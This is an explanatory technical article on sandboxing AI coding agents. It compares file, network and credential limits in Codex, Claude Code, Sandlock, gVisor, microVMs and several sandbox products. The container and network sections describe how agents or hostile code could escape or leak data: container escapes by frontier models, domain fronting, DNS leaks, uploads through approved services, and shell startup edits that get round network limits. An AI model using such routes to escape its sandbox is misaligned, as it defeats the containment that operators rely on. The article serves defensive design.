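Windows makes two checks on every write. The user must have permission, and so must at least one of the three identities named in the restricted token: `sandbox-write`, the login session and Everyone. Ana may change her letters, so the first check succeeds. None of the three identities may change them, so the second check fails and the command gets an "Access is denied" error. Child processes receive the same restricted token. Because the token includes Everyone, a folder that any user of the computer may write to stays writable in the sandbox.

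The second check covers only writes, so the command can read whatever the user can. The current design runs commands under separate Windows accounts, mainly so that firewall rules can apply to them. Windows normally stops one account from reading another's profile folder, which would have kept Ana's documents private. But OpenAI wants sandboxed commands to be able to read whatever the user can, so its setup program lets the sandbox accounts read the user's profile folder.

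Access lists are stored on disk, so the policy is slow to change in a large project. On macOS, by contrast, Codex can generate a new profile for the next command. The older design remains as a fallback when a user can't get administrator approval for the setup. OpenAI describes it as weaker, and it can't enforce every combination of readable and writable folders.

Windows may eventually take over this work. In June, Microsoft (2026) released an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers, which lets a developer declare an agent's limits for Windows to enforce. The project's description lists read-only and writable paths, but Microsoft says denied paths don't yet work on Windows. The preview therefore couldn't enforce a policy like Ana's, which protects a secret file inside a writable project.

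### The file boundaries of Codex and Claude Code

The table shows the boundaries that OpenAI documented in mid-2026 and Anthropic documented in October 2026. These boundaries apply to shell commands when the sandbox is on.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Writable by default | The workspace and temporary folders such as `/tmp` | The working directory, a temporary folder for each user, and folders the user has added |
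| Protected inside the workspace | All of `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` | Claude Code's own settings, commands and hooks; hooks and `config` in `.git`; shell startup files; `.mcp.json`; the editor folders `.vscode` and `.idea` |
| Readable by default | Almost everything the user can read | Almost everything the user can read, except certain denied folders |

Both products protect workspace files that other programs will later run or read settings from. A Git hook, for example, is a script that Git runs automatically at certain points, such as before a commit. If an agent wrote one, it would later run with all of Ana's permissions, as would a line added to her shell startup file. Anthropic also points out that a command able to edit Claude Code's configuration could grant itself permissions, or add a hook that Claude Code would run outside the sandbox.

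Codex makes the whole `.git` folder read-only. This is simple and hard to get wrong, but a commit writes to that folder, so the agent can't make one without leaving the sandbox. Claude Code protects only the dangerous parts, so its agent can commit freely, but Anthropic has to keep a longer list complete. For example, the list covers files called `HEAD`, `objects` and `refs` at the top of the project, which could make Git treat the project folder itself as a repository and read its configuration from there.

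If a protected file does not exist yet, there is nothing to mount read-only on Linux. Claude Code solves this by creating an empty placeholder, which it removes when the command ends. If something kills the session before this cleanup, the placeholder remains and can stop Claude Code from saving its settings. According to OpenAI's description, Codex protects `.agents` and `.codex` only where those folders already exist.

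Neither list can cover everything a person might run later. A project's build scripts, for example, stay writable because editing them is part of the agent's job, so the user may run scripts the agent has changed.

Both products allow broad read access for compatibility, since compilers and package managers read from many places. Users of either product can narrow it. A Codex profile can deny access to the entire file system except the workspace and a minimal set of system folders. In Claude Code, the `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` setting hides home directories and other places where users keep files. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credential files to block, so without this setting users have to name the files themselves.

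Users should test such a setting before they trust it. Duke University's guide for its Codex users, *Introduction and Control Model*, reported that in April 2026 Codex could read almost anything on the computer, regardless of its configuration. OpenAI has continued to develop its permission profiles since then and still labels them beta, so the finding may be out of date. Users can check their own installation by asking the agent to print a harmless file from a denied folder.

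### Sandlock: fixed rules and run-time decisions

The policies described so far are fixed before the command starts. This is awkward for agents because the right limits can change partway through a task. For example, installing a project's packages requires the network, but running its tests may not. Wang and Zheng built Sandlock, released in May 2026, to combine fixed rules with decisions made while a command runs.

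Sandlock enforces every rule it can in the kernel. Landlock limits which folders a process can read or write, and a seccomp filter blocks dangerous system calls that Landlock doesn't cover. If a decision depends on something known only at run time, such as the address a program wants to contact, the filter pauses the system call and passes it to a supervisor, an ordinary process outside the sandbox. The supervisor can allow the call, refuse it, or carry it out itself and return the result. It can also divert file changes into a separate copy for later review.

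To launch a command, Sandlock creates a child process, which applies the Landlock rules to itself and then installs the seccomp filter. The child waits until the supervisor is ready before starting the untrusted program, so no untrusted code runs unsupervised. None of these steps requires administrator rights.

Supervisors of this kind are open to the same sort of race as path checks in file tools. After the supervisor has approved an argument in the program's memory, another thread can change it before the kernel reads it. Sandlock deals with this in three ways:

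- File paths never go through a run-time approval. Landlock checks them in the kernel, where the program can't swap them.
- For a network connection, the supervisor copies the address, checks its copy and makes the connection itself from that copy.
- Before it examines the arguments of a new program, the supervisor freezes every process and thread that could change them. If it can't, it refuses the call.

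An application that uses Sandlock can supply a function that the supervisor calls at such moments. When the test runner starts, the function might cut off network access and block another folder for the rest of the run. Wang and Zheng treat a program's name as a sign that the task has entered a new phase, not as a security boundary, since hostile code can rename a tool or include its own version. The kernel's rules then confine the process.

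Sandlock can also split a task into stages with different limits. In one example, the first stage can read a folder of private data and passes a file's contents to a second stage, which can't read the folder. An attacker who took over the second stage could see the text it received but couldn't open the folder. The split limits what each stage can access but doesn't check what passes between them, so the first stage could still send harmful text.

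Sandlock requires Landlock version 6 or later, which means Linux 6.12 or later, and refuses to run on older kernels. Salaün recommends that most software instead use whatever protections the kernel offers. That is sensible for a program that guards against its own bugs, because some protection is better than none. But refusing to run is better for a user who runs a stranger's code because they expect the sandbox to contain it.

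Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock's enforcement with ten checks, and all ten gave the result the policy required. A program could read and write only inside the permitted folders and connect only to a listed host. Only a stage with access to a private folder could read it. A program that exceeded its process limit got an error, and Sandlock stopped one that exceeded its memory limit.

The ten checks show that the basic rules work, but ten is a small number, and Wang and Zheng chose the checks. All are ordinary requests with a known right answer, and none is a determined attempt to break out. Sandlock's threat model excludes kernel flaws and attackers who already have administrator rights. Because the confined program uses the host's kernel, one exploitable kernel bug could defeat every rule described in this section. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel,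 for hostile code from many different users.

Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command, the median of 20 runs on one workstation, and a container took far longer. At 60 commands a minute, that comes to 0.3 seconds of waiting each minute. The database server Redis ran as fast in the sandbox as outside it, within measurement noise. But Redis mostly answers requests from memory, and a coding agent's work is closer to a large build that opens thousands of files while the supervisor intercepts its file operations. Wang and Zheng give no figures for such a build. For small network messages, the supervisor raised the median round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds, which is negligible next to the time a call to a model takes.

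### Limits on memory, processes and disk space

A program that stays within its file policy can still make the computer unusable by using up the memory, starting endless processes or filling the disk. This can be a deliberate attack or an accident, such as a test that never stops running.

Control groups, or cgroups, are a strong Linux tool for the first two problems. The kernel counts what a group of processes uses and enforces a maximum. Sandlock doesn't use cgroups, because they can require rights that ordinary users lack, so its supervisor does the counting instead. If a program asks for too much memory, the supervisor terminates it. If it tries to start too many processes, the attempt fails with "Resource temporarily unavailable". Sandlock counts all the memory a program reserves, even if the program never uses it, so a low limit may stop programs that reserve much more than they use.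 Wang and Zheng consider this approach adequate for buggy code but recommend cgroups against code that is trying to exhaust the machine.

`bwrap` can limit the size of a temporary folder that it keeps in memory. One of Sandlock's storage methods has a quota for file changes, and a program that exceeds it gets the error "No space left on device". A project folder mounted directly from the host has no such limit by default, so an agent with write access can fill the disk unless the folder has its own partition or quota.

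## Containers, intermediary kernels and virtual machines

Containers, like the file limits described so far, depend on the host's kernel. gVisor, an open-source system from Google, puts a second kernel between the program and the host's kernel. A virtual machine runs a complete operating system with its own kernel.

To compare containers, intermediary kernels and virtual machines, suppose Ana's agent downloads a script and runs it in a sandbox. The script opens `/work/notes.txt`, a file the sandbox lets it read.

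### Containers

The processes in a container are ordinary host processes. A program called a container runtime, often runc, uses namespaces to give them their own view of the computer's files, processes and network. The files usually come from an image, which is a packaged file system with the required software installed.

When the script opens `notes.txt`, its system call goes straight to the host's kernel, which handles it without involving any other program. The kernel runs the container's seccomp filter, if there is one, then follows the path through the container's mounts, checks the permissions and returns a handle to the file.

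One exploitable flaw in the host's kernel is enough for an escape from a container, as Podala Narasimha notes in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026). A flaw in the container runtime can also be enough, because the runtime sets up the mounts that hide the host's files. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models often escape containers that have common configuration errors.

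On a Mac, Linux containers can't use the host's kernel, because it isn't Linux. Prasakis points out that tools such as Docker Desktop run them inside a Linux virtual machine. The containers share the virtual machine's kernel.

### gVisor

gVisor's main component is the Sentry, an ordinary host program that does the work of a kernel for the sandboxed processes. It has its own versions of Linux's system calls, file systems, memory management and network code, written from scratch in the programming language Go. If a sandboxed process asks for its own identifying number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in its own table and the host's kernel plays no part in the answer.

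Opening a file on the host takes more steps, which gVisor's *Security Model* and the project's other documentation describe:

1. The script makes its system call, and gVisor intercepts it before the host's kernel can carry it out.
2. The Sentry follows the path and checks permissions using its own code.
3. The Sentry can't open host files itself, so it sends a request to the Gofer, a separate host process that manages the container's files.
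4. The Gofer opens the file with a system call to the host's kernel and passes the handle to the Sentry.
5. The Sentry keeps this handle and uses it when the script reads the file.

The `directfs` option lets the Sentry open files directly, so an attacker who took over the Sentry could open them directly too.

A flaw in the Sentry could give the script control of the Sentry's process, but that process runs in an empty mount namespace, and a seccomp filter blocks many of its system calls. According to gVisor, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel to break out, and the two share no code. Even without breaking out, an attacker who controlled the Sentry could use any file handles it already held. The Gofer has more access than the Sentry, so a flaw there would also be serious.

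### Virtual machines and microVMs

In a virtual machine, the sandboxed programs run on a guest kernel, which runs as if it had a computer to itself. The host's hypervisor uses processor features to keep the guest's memory separate. On Linux, the hypervisor is usually KVM, which is part of the host's kernel. The virtual machine monitor (VMM), a program on the host, imitates devices such as a disk and a network card.

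A microVM has only a few emulated devices. Firecracker, a VMM from AWS, launched with little more than a virtual disk and a network card. Kata Containers runs ordinary container images, placing each container or small group of containers in a lightweight virtual machine.

If `notes.txt` is on the microVM's own disk, the request goes as follows:

1. The script's system call goes to the guest kernel, which follows the path and checks permissions.
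2. If the file's contents are already in the guest's memory, the guest kernel returns them and the host does nothing.
3. Otherwise, the guest kernel asks the virtual disk for a numbered block of data. The hypervisor passes the request to the VMM.
4. The VMM reads that block from a large file on the host that holds the virtual disk, and returns the data to the guest.

The host's kernel never receives the path `/work/notes.txt`. But many agent products also share a project folder from the host, in which case a file-sharing program on the host must open the real file.

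A flaw in the guest kernel can give the script control of everything in the virtual machine, but reaching the host requires a flaw in the hypervisor, the VMM or the file-sharing program. If the VMM is also confined, as Firecracker's process can be, an attacker who takes it over may still be unable to reach the host's files.

Hypervisors have flaws. iximiuz Labs' online course *Running Firecracker Under the Jailer* is unavailable because its provider switched off nested virtualization (running one virtual machine inside another), citing a series of serious vulnerabilities in KVM and the Linux kernel.

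gVisor's developers call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, but argue that virtualization hardware doesn't make a system secure by itself. Code that imitates devices can be more complicated than a simple system call, and some VMMs run it without further confinement. They have an interest in the comparison, but flaws published in 2026 support the point.

### A comparison of five sandbox products

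*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) examines five products that run code for AI agents, each installed with its default settings on the same Linux server. It also examines the published flaws and updates of the engine that provides each product's isolation. The data are from May 2026.

| Product and engine | Design | Different system calls made to the host | Host details visible, out of 28 | Published engine flaws in two years | Engine version |
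|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis, Cloud Hypervisor | MicroVM | 8 | 1 | 2, including 1 possible escape | Unchanged for 471 days |
| E2B, Firecracker | MicroVM | 13 | 0 | 2, both escapes or possible escapes | Unchanged for 399 days if self-hosted, unknown in E2B's cloud |
| Microsandbox, libkrun | MicroVM | 25 | 0 | 0 | Current |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 41 | 2 | 3, no escapes | Current |
| Daytona, runc | Container | 62 | 10 | 4, all escapes | Current |

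Daytona is a poor example of containers in general because it runs its containers in Docker's privileged mode, which turns off Docker's default seccomp filter and AppArmor protections. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that users could not restore these, or three other common protections, without changing Daytona's source code. An ordinary Docker container keeps the seccomp filter, which allows 361 system calls unconditionally and some others conditionally, but it still shares the host's kernel.

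**System calls.** The system-call column shows how many different system calls each engine made to the host's kernel while a small data-analysis program ran 100 times. A microVM makes few because its guest kernel handles most of the program's requests. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also read the engines' seccomp filters. Firecracker's filter allows 55 system calls and gVisor's allows 84, while Microsandbox and Daytona had no filter on the processes examined.

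Fewer calls mean an attacker can reach less of the host's kernel, but the count doesn't measure how many flaws remain in the reachable part or in the engine. Firecracker had the tightest filter of the five, yet both of its recent flaws crossed the boundary with the host. One let a guest write out of bounds in the VMM's memory. The other was in the program that sets up Firecracker's confinement, and could let an attacker overwrite files on the host.

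Another test counted how many of 14 features associated with past attacks a sandboxed program could reach. gVisor exposed 5, E2B 7, Microsandbox and Daytona 11 each, and Arrakis 12. These counts are hard to compare across designs because a program in Daytona reaches the features in the host's kernel, while a program in a microVM mostly reaches them in the guest's kernel. A successful attack on the guest's kernel would still leave the program inside the virtual machine. Arrakis scored worst partly because its guests can start their own virtual machines, which exposes more of the hypervisor. Its developers could remove that exposure by turning off nested virtualization.

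**Host information.** The 28 checks covered details such as the host's processor model and name. A program in Daytona could read the host's processor model, total memory, kernel version and disk serial numbers, among other things. Such details can help an attacker recognize a machine and work out which security updates it lacks. gVisor exposed the host's total memory and hardware model, and Arrakis exposed the processor model, though a setting can hide it. These leaks don't by themselves let a program escape the sandbox, and a product without them could still have a serious flaw in its VMM.

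Three of the four runc escapes published over two years came out on the same day in November 2025, and all three involved mistakes in how runc prepares mounts. gVisor's three published flaws from that period either disclosed information or had effects confined to the sandbox. The Linux kernel accumulated about 3,500 published vulnerabilities in the same two years. Many would not help an attacker in a container, but the number shows how much code a container relies on.

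These counts also depend on how thoroughly people have looked for flaws. The clearest example is libkrun's count of zero. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no public program of fuzzing (automated testing with large numbers of unusual inputs) and no academic study of libkrun, so they treat its record as unmeasured. Of the five engines, only gVisor had continuous fuzzing with public results. Cloud Hypervisor's developers had written a fuzzing test for their virtual disk code, but their automated checks only compiled it and never ran it. An outside researcher later found a flaw in that code by hand that, according to the official advisory, could lead to a full escape. The companies behind these engines may do more testing in private.

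**Updates.** The developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor almost always released a fix on the day they announced a flaw, mostly because they hold back the announcement until the fix is ready. Products took much longer to include the fixes. Arrakis had missed 12 releases of Cloud Hypervisor, including fixes for both flaws in the table. E2B's self-hosted version lacked a fix that Firecracker had released 44 days earlier, but Daytona received a current runc through Docker. A well-maintained container may therefore lack known flaws that an out-of-date microVM still has, even though the microVM's design is stronger.

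Andronchik and Lokhmakov did not try to break out of any of the products, and they refuse to combine their results into a ranking. They assume that one organization runs untrusted code on its own server, and they exclude attacks between customers who share a server and attacks that infer secrets from processor behavior. The products have probably changed since May. According to Prasakis, Daytona moved its development to private repositories in June, which makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the work.

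### Start-up time and other costs

Wang and Zheng list approximate start-up times in a table comparing the features of Sandlock and several other tools. The right-hand column here multiplies their figures by 60 to show the total start-up time for each minute of commands, if an agent runs one command a second, each in a new sandbox.

| Tool | Start-up time | Waiting time per minute |
|---|---|---|
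| Sandlock | 6 ms | 0.4 seconds |
| Bubblewrap and similar tools | 30 ms | 1.8 seconds |
| Firecracker | 100 ms | 6 seconds |
| gVisor | 200 ms | 12 seconds |
| Rootless Docker | 300 ms | 18 seconds |

Rootless Docker is a version of Docker whose central process runs without administrator rights. Wang and Zheng don't say how they obtained the figures for tools other than their own, so the table is a rough guide. Other sources give similar or slightly longer times for Firecracker. AWS gives less than 125 ms, and *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system that starts a new Firecracker microVM for every agent job, reports times in the low hundreds of milliseconds.

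In their own tests, Wang and Zheng compared Sandlock only with ordinary Docker, whose central process runs as administrator. They chose it because it is common and performs better than the rootless version. Docker took roughly a quarter of a second to run a trivial command, about 44 times as long as Sandlock. Redis handled about 76% as many requests in Docker as without a sandbox, and its slowest 1% of requests took about three times as long. However, Docker matched the unconfined speed in the test of small network messages that slowed Sandlock. All the tests ran on one laptop-class computer, and none included gVisor or Firecracker.

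Start-up time matters much less if a sandbox stays open for a whole session. An agent that runs 500 commands in one microVM waits for it to start only once.

gVisor also slows some work after it has started. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports on agents that run under gVisor in a healthcare company. Opening a network connection took 2 to 5 ms longer, and reading files in sequence took 20% to 40% longer. These delays hardly mattered there because the agents spent most of their time waiting 0.5 to 3 seconds for each response from a model. A coding agent that compiles a large project reads many more files and would probably notice the difference. Programs can also fail under gVisor if they need a Linux feature that the Sentry doesn't provide, such as `io_uring`, a fast method of reading and writing data.

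Virtual machines usually need more memory because each runs its own kernel and the host has to set memory aside for it. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, the default guest had about 0.5 GB of memory in E2B and Microsandbox but 19 GB in Arrakis.

### Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel

Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel both run the whole agent in a microVM on the developer's own computer, so one boundary confines the harness, its file tools and its shell commands, rather than only the shell commands.

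Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that each local sandbox is a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The agent can become administrator inside the virtual machine because Docker relies on the hypervisor to protect the host. Each sandbox also has its own copy of Docker Engine, the service that builds and runs containers, so the agent can use containers without access to the host's Docker service. A proxy on the host handles the sandbox's outgoing connections. Deleting the sandbox also deletes the virtual machine and its disk.

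Some things still cross the boundary. By default, `sbx run`, the command that starts an agent, shares the current folder with the sandbox, and the agent can change the real files there. A program in the sandbox can also put text on the host's clipboard, so Docker advises users who have run untrusted code to check the clipboard before pasting. Users can also connect add-on tools that give the agent extra functions. Some of these run on the host, where the microVM doesn't limit what they can do.

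SideKernel, which Prasakis built for Claude Code on Macs, has a smaller design:

- The VMM is a program on the Mac that uses Apple's Virtualization framework.
- The guest runs a small Linux kernel from the Kata project and a version of Ubuntu Linux. SideKernel checks both against fixed digital fingerprints, so that nobody can substitute altered copies unnoticed.
- A small program in the guest shares the current folder using VirtioFS, a method of passing file requests between a virtual machine and its host. It communicates with the Mac through a virtual socket, a direct channel between the two.
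- A proxy on the Mac adds the login details to Claude Code's requests, which keeps them out of the sandbox in normal use.

SideKernel starts a new microVM each time and discards changes to its system unless the user saves them. The agent can ask for a file from elsewhere on the Mac, and the user approves the request in a window outside the sandbox.

Prasakis made some choices for convenience that weaken the boundary. For instance, if a program in the sandbox starts a web server, SideKernel automatically makes it available on the Mac. This lets a developer open a test website immediately, but a hostile program could also present a harmful service there. SideKernel has had no formal security review, and the argument for its safety is based on its architecture. Prasakis compared it with four similar products in 23 tests. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three each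 passed 12. The tests covered ease of use, such as whether a user could paste an image into a session, and none involved trying to escape the sandbox.

Because the guest is Linux, neither product suits every task on a Mac. An agent in SideKernel can't test a native Mac application, for example, but an agent confined by Seatbelt can use the Mac's own tools.

### A process sandbox or a separate kernel

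Wang and Zheng argue for process sandboxes, such as Sandlock, on developers' machines. Coding agents run many short commands, and the person waiting notices a delay before each one. Developers may not have administrator rights, and some computers lack the virtualization features a microVM needs. A process sandbox also uses the compilers and other software already installed, so nobody has to build and update an image. People are more likely to leave a sandbox on if it causes little trouble.

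A process sandbox is also enough for accidents such as the home-directory deletions, which did not involve a kernel exploit.

The argument for a separate kernel is strongest when the code may have been written to attack the sandbox. gVisor's developers describe a program under Landlock, seccomp or namespaces as "only one system call away from host compromise", because it still makes system calls directly to the host's kernel. Seccomp can block some calls, but a build needs many others, and an attacker can still reach a flaw in any of those. With a separate kernel, exploiting a flaw in ordinary Linux file or process code usually gives the attacker control of only the sandbox. *Tracekit Box* uses Firecracker for this reason, calling it the strongest isolation that starts fast enough to give every job its own virtual machine.

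Wang and Zheng recommend microVMs for hostile code on services whose customers share computers. Code that escapes one customer's sandbox could expose all the other customers, and an attacker can rent space on such a service and try repeatedly. A single developer's laptop isn't shared, but a malicious package can still carry a kernel exploit, and the laptop may hold keys to many other systems. The choice of sandbox therefore depends on what the code's author might be able to do as well as on the number of users.

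Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs but says comparing them with macOS Seatbelt is harder, because the answer depends on which attacks a user wants to stop. No study cited here has tested the two against the same attacks. Users can also combine different kinds of sandbox. gVisor's default method of intercepting system calls needs no virtualization hardware, so it works well inside a virtual machine. A process sandbox can protect selected files from an agent that already runs in a microVM.

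## Limits on network access and credentials

An agent can leak a secret without changing any file, so the kernel's limits on file writes don't prevent leaks. By default, shell commands in Codex and Claude Code can read almost everything the user can. A malicious installer in Ana's sandbox could therefore read her private login key and send it to a server on the internet.

A microVM with open internet access doesn't prevent this either, as Tuttle (2026) argues in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*. Tuttle was writing for Vercel, a cloud company that offers sandboxes with a built-in network filter.

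Developers often pass keys to programs in environment variables, so a rule that hides a credentials folder leaves those keys exposed. Claude Code can remove chosen variables before each sandboxed command runs, but the user has to list them.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Claude Code has a setting that turns off the sandbox's file limits but keeps its network limits, for users who only want to restrict where commands connect. Anthropic warns that a command could then widen its own access by changing files that later commands run or read. For example, a line added to a user's shell startup file would later run with the user's full internet access, so the program could escape the network limits even if they worked correctly.

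Wang and Zheng use Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication. Removing any one of the three prevents theft by prompt injection. If Ana has an agent review a stranger's project in a sandbox that doesn't contain her private files, an injected instruction can't make the agent leak them. If the sandbox has her files but no network access, the agent can't send them anywhere directly. The untrusted content is usually the hardest to remove, because the agent's task is to read it.

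A command's output can leave the computer even when the command has no network access. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the harness sends each tool's output there.

### A connection under a network allowlist

A network allowlist is a list of the only destinations that sandboxed code may contact. A proxy, a program that makes connections for other programs, usually enforces it. Suppose a sandboxed command in Claude Code runs `npm install`, which downloads packages from `registry.npmjs.org`. Anthropic describes these steps:

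1. Claude Code starts the command with no direct route to the network. On Linux, the command gets its own network namespace, which has no outside connection. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy.
2. Environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` tell npm to send its request to the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox.
3. The proxy compares the requested hostname with the user's allowed and denied domains. It always refuses a denied domain.
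4. If the hostname is on neither list, the command waits for a decision, unless the user has chosen a strict allowlist. In that case, the proxy refuses at once.
5. The proxy looks up the address of an approved hostname. It refuses to connect if the name leads only to local addresses, such as Ana's own machine or the address where cloud servers fetch their settings.
6. The proxy connects to the server and passes data in both directions.

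The first step makes the others enforceable. If the command had its own route to the internet, a hostile program could ignore the proxy variables. In Claude Code's sandbox, a program that ignores them has no connection. This also breaks some harmless tools, including plain `ssh` and most database drivers, which don't use the proxy and so can't reach even an approved host. A user can run such a tool outside the sandbox, but it then runs without file or network limits.

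The list of allowed domains starts empty, and the permission mode determines how new domains are handled. The user may get a prompt and can approve the domain for the session or permanently. In auto mode, the model lists the extra hosts a command needs, and a separate classifier model reviews them together with the command. Approval lasts only while that command runs. In `bypassPermissions` mode, the proxy lets commands reach unlisted hosts unless the user or an administrator has locked the list.

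OpenAI (2026) describes a similar policy for its internal use of Codex. Its published example allows OpenAI's own domains and a Microsoft login site, and blocks pastebin.com, where people can publish text. Unfamiliar domains need approval.

Vercel's firewall runs on the host, outside the microVM, and redirects the sandbox's connections through itself, so it doesn't depend on proxy variables. But according to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, the default policy allows access to the whole public internet, so users have to set a stricter one to limit access.

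DNS lookups need limits too. Before connecting to a hostname, a program normally asks a DNS server for its address. That query can reach servers run by the domain's owner, so a hostile program can leak data by hiding it in the names it looks up. Vercel blocks lookups under its `deny-all` policy and filters them under domain rules, but a policy that lists only IP address ranges leaves them unrestricted. Sandlock looks up each allowed hostname once, at the start, and keeps the result, so nobody can redirect an approved name to a different machine while the program runs.

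### What a domain list cannot see

Most web traffic is encrypted with TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS. When a connection begins, the program normally sends the server's hostname unencrypted. Vercel's firewall reads the hostname and forwards the rest of the traffic without decrypting it. Claude Code's proxy also filters connections by hostname and, by default, doesn't decrypt the traffic. Either one can detect that Ana's sandbox contacted github.com, but not whether the request fetched a library or uploaded her letters.

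A program can also get around hostname limits through domain fronting, in which it gives an approved hostname when it opens the connection and a different one inside the encrypted request. If the same servers handle both sites, the request may reach the unapproved site. Vercel notes that many providers reject such mismatches, but its own firewall doesn't prevent them by default. Vercel recommends allowing narrow hostnames whose servers host nothing else.

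Data can also leave through an approved service that is working normally. GitHub hosts other people's repositories as well as Ana's, so a program that can reach github.com may be able to upload her files to someone else's account. Anthropic and Docker both warn about allowing broad domains for this reason. A shorter list of allowed domains helps, but many coding tasks need at least one service that accepts uploads.

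The proxy can apply finer rules, based on a request's method and path, if it decrypts the traffic. It presents its own certificate to the program, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real server. The sandbox has to trust the authority that issued the proxy's certificate, and Vercel creates a separate authority for each sandbox. In one of Vercel's examples, a sandbox may send `POST` requests to paths beginning with `/v1/` on one server, and the firewall rejects everything else.

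In Vercel's firewall, a rule for a particular path doesn't block other paths. A request that matches no rule goes through to the approved domain, so the user has to add a final rule that rejects unmatched requests. Even with correct rules, a proxy that checks only the path will pass a permitted upload whatever it contains. Claude Code has an experimental setting that makes its own proxy decrypt traffic, but this doesn't filter content, so users who want filtering have to supply their own proxy.

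Network filters can also have flaws. Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the security startup AIR had found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's filter that could let an agent leak data through an approved server. Vercel did not yet have a fix, according to Smalley.

A user can also limit how long a sandbox has network access. Vercel lets users change the network policy while a sandbox is running. In an example from its documentation, the sandbox installs packages and downloads a dataset with the internet open, then loses all access before further work begins. But a malicious package could leave a program running that sends the dataset out before the network closes. It would be safer to install the packages first, then allow access only to the dataset's server during the download, and then close the network.

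### Keeping keys out of the sandbox

An agent often needs a key to do its work, for instance to open a pull request on GitHub. If the key is in a file or an environment variable inside the sandbox, any program there that can read it can copy it, and an attacker can go on using the copy after the sandbox has stopped. A credential proxy adds the key to the request outside the sandbox instead. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how this works in Docker Sandboxes:

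1. Ana stores her GitHub token on the host, normally in the operating system's keychain.
2. The sandbox receives a placeholder instead of the token.
3. A program in the sandbox sends GitHub an HTTPS request with the placeholder in it.
4. The proxy on the host intercepts the request and checks whether its destination matches a service for which Ana has stored a credential. If it does, the proxy puts the real token in the request.
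5. The proxy forwards the request to GitHub over an encrypted connection.

If a malicious package sends the sandbox's environment variables to an attacker, the attacker gets only a placeholder credential that GitHub won't accept. Docker's proxy doesn't add stored credentials to unencrypted HTTP requests, since anyone on the network path could read them.

Cloudflare (2026) has a similar system that can use a different key for each sandbox. If the operator replaces a key, the next request uses the new one.

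Claude Code can also replace credentials with placeholders, a feature called masking. It requires the experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. Without that setting, the server receives the placeholder and the login fails, but nothing leaks. Other mistakes can expose real credentials. If the user doesn't specify which hosts may receive a masked token, the proxy inserts the real token in requests to any allowed domain. On Linux, the user can also give a pattern that identifies the secret part of a credential file. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code leaves the whole file readable by default. Anthropic recommends blocking access to the file if the pattern might miss a secret.

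A credential proxy prevents an agent from copying a key, but the agent can still use the key. If Ana's token permits deleting repositories, a hijacked agent can send GitHub a request to delete one, and the proxy will add the token. The agent can also use the token to upload private data to the approved service. The main protection is to give the token few permissions. Tuttle recommends this even though Vercel's firewall can also restrict a credential to certain paths and types of request.

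A proxy can also check the agent's request before adding the key. In Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code, the Git program in the sandbox logs in to a proxy with a limited credential. The proxy checks the operation, for example by confirming that the agent is pushing only to the branch chosen for the task, and then adds the real GitHub token. According to Anthropic, the real token never enters the sandbox. A hijacked agent could still push harmful code to the permitted branch, where a reviewer would have to catch it.

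SSH keys raise the same problem. Docker Sandboxes can forward requests to an SSH agent, a program on the host that holds login keys and signs with them on request. Code in the sandbox can't copy the keys, but it can request signatures, so it could log in to any server that accepts Ana's key if the network rules allow the connection.

A service may also send a secret back, for example in an error message that repeats the request. For credentials that users define, Docker's proxy looks for the secret in responses and hides it. The filter recognizes several common encodings, but it can miss a secret split across fields, and it doesn't inspect WebSocket messages, which some programs use for continuous two-way communication.

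The proxy is a valuable target because it can use the real keys. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes that let a malicious add-on, once the user had approved it, send a developer's real key to an attacker. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0.

### Splitting a task into stages

If a task needs private data, untrusted content and network access, it may be possible to split it so that no single process has all three. Sandlock can do this with a pipeline of separately confined stages, each passing its output to the next.

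Suppose Ana wants to check, in two stages, whether a stranger's project uses packages with known security flaws. The first stage has no network access. It reads the project and lists the package names and versions. The second stage has network access and looks up each listed package in an online database, but it can't read the project or any of Ana's private files. A malicious script that took over the first stage couldn't contact its author, and an attacker who took over the second stage would find only the list.

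Researchers had already proposed dividing agents this way, for example in dual-LLM designs, where the model that reads untrusted text is separate from the part of the system that can take sensitive actions. Wang and Zheng present Sandlock as a way to enforce such a division with the operating system instead of relying on the model's judgment.

They state two limits. The first is that Sandlock doesn't check the data that passes between stages. If Ana had let the first stage read her private files, a hostile script could have put a password in the list, disguised as a package name, and the second stage would have sent it out in a lookup. The list could also contain an injected instruction. If a model with access to her files and the internet later read it, separating the stages would have given her little protection. Accepting only valid package names would reduce both risks, but Ana would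 have to add that check herself.

The second limit is that the pipeline's designer has to divide the task correctly. Sandlock enforces the division but can't show that the stage reading untrusted content will never need the network, or that the networked stage will never need private data. If the first stage turned out to need a download, Ana might give it network access and lose the protection. Some tasks, such as debugging private code while reading advice on the web, don't divide well.

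### Red Hat's test of two combined sandboxes

In July 2026, the software company Red Hat published a test of two sandboxes. OpenShift sandboxed containers, a Red Hat product based on Kata Containers, runs an agent in a microVM but doesn't filter its network traffic. OpenShell, from NVIDIA, uses Landlock, seccomp and a network proxy, but shares the host's kernel. Red Hat says the proxy refuses all connections by default and can check the destination, the port, the program making the request, and optionally the HTTP method and path.

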